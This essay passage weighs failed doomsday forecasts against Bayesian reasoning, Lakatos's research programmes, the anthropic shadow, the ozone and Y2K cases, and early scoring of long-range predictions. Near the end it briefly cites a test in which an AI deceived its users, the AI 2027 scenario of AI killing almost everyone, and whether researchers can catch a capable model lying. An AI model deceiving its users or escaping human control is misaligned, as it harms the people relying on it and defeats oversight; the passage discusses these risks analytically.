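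### Keeping the mechanism and moving the date

Most forecasters who miss a date do not go over to the rival's view. They say that the danger is real and will come later. To see what survival does to that claim, take a reader who spreads belief over three possibilities:

| View | Belief before the date | Chance it gave to survival | Belief after the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by the date | 30% | 5% | 2% |
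| Same mechanism, but decades later | 20% | 98% | 28% |
| No extinction from this cause | 50% | 99% | 70% |

Survival nearly rules out the first view but barely changes the relative odds of the other two. The odds of a later extinction against none fall from 0.40 before the date to 0.396 after it. The reader's total belief in the mechanism falls from 50% to 30%, so the missed date is real evidence against the mechanism but far from a refutation.

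The calculation is fair only because the reader had already given the later date 20%. Suppose a forecaster had instead put 95% on the stated date, 1% on a later one and 4% on no extinction. Once the stated date passed, the forecaster would have to keep the last two in proportion, which would put a later extinction at 20%. Moving the whole 95% to a new date would be cheating, because the forecaster had given the later date only 1% beforehand.

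A new date is also easier to accept if the reasons for it lead to new predictions that people can check. The philosopher Imre Lakatos made this the test of good science. He judged whole series of theories, which he called research programmes, because scientists rarely drop a theory when one observation contradicts it, and instead protect its core and adjust the assumptions around it. For example, Newton's theory of gravitation could not properly explain the motion of the moon when he published it.

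Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, called a series of theories theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true. A series that fails either test is degenerating. He particularly disliked repairs that remove a contradiction by reinterpreting a theory's words so that it claims less. Camping did this when he reinterpreted his predicted day of great earthquakes as an invisible judgment.

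In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) contrasts Newton's programme with Marxism. Marx's followers predicted that workers would grow poorer and that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialised country. When neither happened, they gave explanations that Lakatos complained were invented after the event. His example for Newton's programme is Edmond Halley, who used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which came back after both men had died.

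Lakatos was wrong to say that Halley had calculated the comet's return to the minute, and the true story is a better example. In November 1758 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut announced that the comet would be late. He had worked out how far Jupiter and Saturn would delay it, and expected it to pass closest to the sun in mid-April 1759, give or take a month. It did so on 13 March. Clairaut changed the date and kept the theory, but he announced the change in advance, calculated it from the same law of gravitation, and gave a window narrow enough that the comet could have arrived outside it.

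A climate forecaster could do something similar. If extinction is late because the oceans have absorbed more heat than expected, measurements of ocean temperature should show that heat. The prediction must also be one that rival theories would not make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) stresses that novelty in his sense is comparative, so predicting what everyone already expects earns no credit. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, although Lakatos followed Karl Popper in doubting that theories have useful probabilities. If a theory gives some fact a 90% chance and its rivals give it 2%, observing the fact multiplies the theory's odds against those rivals by 45. The odds stay the same if the rivals also gave the fact a 90% chance.

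Lakatos thought that a young research programme might need decades to succeed, and that people could honestly stick with a degenerating one as long as they kept the record of its failures public. This is sensible advice for a physicist with a promising idea, but it is less useful to someone who is deciding whether to leave a job because of a forecast and needs to know now how likely the forecast is to be right.

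### Why nobody sees an extinction forecast succeed

Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction. Rode and Fischbeck write that apocalyptic forecasts are "observed only in their failure", and a list of expired extinction dates will contain only failures, however good the forecasters were. This excuses only missed predictions of extinction. People would have been alive to record Ehrlich's famines, Maslowski's open ocean and Cochet's collapse if they had happened.

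Ryan Briggs, writing for effective altruists, pointed out that many people have predicted that super-beings would end the world, and that they have always been wrong. Cold Button Issues' *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* used an argument known as the anthropic shadow to reply that survivors were bound to find that such predictions had failed, and that "for all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job."

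Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, developed the argument for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Suppose that a disaster had probability $P$ of happening in some past period, and that our ancestors would have survived it with probability $Q$. Among the worlds that still have people in them, the share with the disaster in their past is

$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}.$$

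If $P$ is 50% and $Q$ is 10%, this comes to 9%. People who estimated the danger from how often such disasters appear in the histories of worlds like theirs would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as $Q$ approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we cannot use history to estimate the probability of an event that would certainly kill everyone. For example, we could not find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck within the last million years, because we would not be here if one had.

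In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* the physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom had already applied this reasoning to the whole history of life. They argued that if intelligent observers take as long to evolve as we did, our survival so far does not rule out that a typical region of space is sterilised as often as every thousand years. If they are right, the factor of 20 worked out above for a failed extinction date disappears, because survivors learn nothing about the risk from having survived.

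Toby Crisford answered with a thought experiment in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022). On his imagined planet, a certain disaster never kills anyone but sometimes turns the sky permanently green. People who still see a blue sky will, on average, have had fewer disasters than the true rate would suggest. Yet they should not raise their estimate of the rate, because a blue sky is also evidence that disasters are rare, and the two corrections cancel exactly. Crisford found no good reason to treat being alive differently from seeing a blue sky.

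Thomas (2024) reaches the same conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a working paper for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. An example of the cancellation is a case where people look back and find no disaster. $Q$ is 10% throughout, while $P$ is 50% in a dangerous world and 5% in a safer one.

| | Dangerous world | Safer world | Factor in favour of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that people exist to look | 55% | 95.5% | 1.74 |
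| Chance of a clean record, given that they exist | 90.9% | 99.5% | 1.09 |
| Chance of both | 50% | 95% | 1.90 |

Someone who uses only the middle row will think a clean record is almost worthless as evidence. Thomas argues that the top row is evidence too. Multiplying the two factors gives 1.90, the same result as a calculation that ignores the anthropic shadow.

Defenders of the shadow must therefore explain why people should ignore the top row. One commenter on Crisford's post argued that since nobody can observe a world without observers, people should take their own existence as given, but later withdrew the argument. Crisford answered it with a game of Russian roulette played with two guns that look alike. One fires 999 times in 1,000, the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and lives. If survival is no evidence of which gun the player picked, the player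 has no reason to prefer that gun to the other for a second round. But players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, and players who switch survive both about once in 1,000.

A dated prediction is more like the roulette example than the history of life, because the people who hear it are already alive and then find out whether they stay alive. The factor of 20 therefore still applies. We can also check this without settling the philosophy. If doomsday preachers were good at predicting catastrophe and humanity had merely been lucky, history should contain many near misses, which survivors can observe. A commenter on the Cold Button Issues post doubted that there had been many, or any, near misses for total extinction.

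### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A forecaster can also say that the catastrophe was avoided because people acted on the warning. This is sometimes true, but it always suits the forecaster, so it needs evidence that the danger was real and that the action removed it.

The ozone layer is the best case. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the chemicals out, and every country eventually ratified the treaty. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world that had never regulated CFCs, with production growing by 3% a year. In that world, 17% of the 1980 ozone is gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By 2060, the ultraviolet radiation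 that causes sunburn has more than doubled at middle latitudes in the northern summer.

That world is simulated, and the 3% is an assumption. But the defence also rests on observations. A hole had opened over Antarctica before the treaty could take effect, so the harm had begun. The chemicals then fell as the treaty required. According to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), their level over Antarctica has dropped by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. The WMO expects full recovery there around 2066 and sooner elsewhere. The size of the hole in a single year is weaker evidence, and WMO (2025) attributes the small size of the 2024 hole partly to natural variation in the atmosphere.

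The year-2000 bug is a more doubtful case. To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. Some people expected power, transport and banking to fail together on 1 January. Governments and companies spent somewhere between $300 billion and $500 billion on repairs, and almost nothing went wrong. A US Senate committee called its final report *Y2K Aftermath – Crisis Averted*.

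Unlike the ozone layer, the Y2K bug allowed a comparison between those who acted and those who did not. The Australian economist John Quiggin, a sceptic before the date, made this comparison in *The Y2K scare* (2005). Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Much of Eastern Europe ignored it. Neither Italy nor Eastern Europe suffered serious failures, nor did the many small businesses that had done nothing.

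The prediction had also been tested during 1999. Gartner, a consultancy that advised on the bug, estimated that 35% of the failures would come that year, which implies nearly two in 2000 for every one in 1999. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so Quiggin put the best estimate for 2000 at zero. That is too exact, because having no failures in 1999 is consistent with a handful in 2000, though not with a general breakdown. Many organisations had also begun their 2000 financial year in April or July 1999, before finishing their repairs, and Crooked Timber's *An echo of Y2K* (2009) notes that none had serious trouble.

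People who defend the spending object to the comparison. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) says that large companies in Italy and Spain did work on the problem, even if their governments said little, and that countries which started late borrowed solutions from those that started early. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, said many people abroad had been too embarrassed to report their failures, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Quiggin answers that borrowing could not have saved Italy if engineers needed to check vast numbers of individual devices, as the experts had insisted.

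Both sides can be right about different predictions. The bug was real, and in surveys over 70% of American companies had run into it before the date, mostly without their customers noticing. Repairs surely prevented more such glitches, and probably some expensive ones. That is a fair defence of the people who predicted glitches, but not of those who predicted a general collapse, because countries and firms that did far less repair work did not collapse either. Quiggin also explains why it was so tempting to claim that the repairs had worked. An official who argued for waiting until something broke would have been blamed for any failure, while one who argued for repairing everything could credit the repairs if nothing happened.

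### "They were wrong before"

Many people reject a new warning simply because earlier ones failed. They often cite coffee, which some rulers once feared would cause unrest. In *The doomers were right*, algon33 recounts that the AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI doom to fears about coffee.

Scott Alexander attacked this argument on Astral Codex Ten in 2024. He compared it to reasoning that because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, AI must be a kind of fish. One failed alarm proves only that alarms can fail. He tried to find a better version and could not. If the principle is that most technologies turn out fine, it does not explain why people also cite overpopulation, which is not a technology. If it is that the world never ends, most of the failed alarms were about mass death, and mass death has happened, in the Black Death and the Second World War for example.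 (Here he lists disasters rather than successful forecasts of them, which are what the comparison needs.)

Alexander's strongest point is that people who look for false alarms will find them, but they would also find ignored dangers, such as tobacco and leaded petrol, if they looked for those. Arguing from the record would require showing that false alarms outnumber ignored dangers, and he doubts that anyone has done this or could. He admits that his own side also argues from selected examples. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for instance, likes to recall that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This example shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but not that they are wrong about superintelligence.

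The best reply came from a reader in a discussion on Astral Codex Ten. People often answer complaints about the young by quoting Plato, who made the same complaint. The quotation doesn't prove that today's young people are fine, but if people have complained in nearly the same words for over two thousand years, they probably do so whether or not the young are getting worse. By Bayes' rule, an alarm that people raise in 90% of dangerous cases and 30% of harmless ones triples the odds of danger. If they raise it in 90% of both, it doesn't change the odds.

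This is a good argument against believing in a danger because other people are frightened of it. It does not weaken separate evidence for the danger, such as a measured rise in temperature or a test in which an AI deceived its users. Briggs's observation that fears about AI resemble old prophecies of a messiah has the same limit. People may be repeating an ancient story, or, as one reader suggested to him, they may be using a familiar story because the real danger is strange and hard to describe.

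Past failures are stronger evidence against a new warning when they share its forecaster or method. Von Foerster, Maslowski and Wadhams all fitted a curve to past data and extended it until it reached an impossible or extreme value. Their failures are a good reason to distrust the next forecast based only on that method. They are also slightly relevant to Kokotajlo's calculation that AI's boost to programmers doubles every five months, since it too extends a recent trend. They are much less relevant to whether people could control a superintelligence once it existed.

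### Scoring a forecast before its date

Nobody needs to wait for the final date if the forecaster has also predicted things that should happen on the way. McPherson said in 2017 that the planet would be 6 °C above its baseline by the middle of 2018. Suppose that his view of the climate gave this an 80% chance and a conventional view gave it 0.1%. When the heat did not come, the odds moved against him by a factor of

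$$\frac{0.999}{0.2}\approx 5,$$

eight years before his date for extinction. If his view also gave an 80% chance to the industrial collapse he expected that September, and the conventional view 1%, its failure cost him almost another factor of five. The two predictions overlapped, because he thought collapse would cause some of the heat, so the combined loss was less than 25. A follower who kept count would still have had good reason to doubt the extinction date by the end of 2018.

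Predictions of this sort are also the only way an extinction forecast can gain support while people are still alive to see it. If the planet had warmed by 6 °C, the odds would have moved in McPherson's favour by a factor of 800, and everyone would have been right to listen to him.

*Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a public register for long-range forecasts. Each entry would include the date, the probability, the evidence and the conditions under which the forecast holds. Forecasts that run for decades would get provisional scores from early indicators, kept separate from scores based on the outcome. Nobody has built the register yet. Recording the conditions would help most with self-defeating warnings, because a forecaster who wrote in 1998 which Y2K repairs would be enough to prevent disaster could not decide in 2000 that whatever people had done was enough.

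Early indicators can help people choose between rival forecasts only where those forecasts disagree. Kokotajlo and his colleagues grade "AI 2027" against events as they happen, but its two endings share the same story until October 2027. Even a perfect score up to that month would not help anyone decide whether AI will kill almost everyone or stay under human control. To test the endings early, the forecasters would have to look at what separates them, such as whether researchers can catch a capable model lying.
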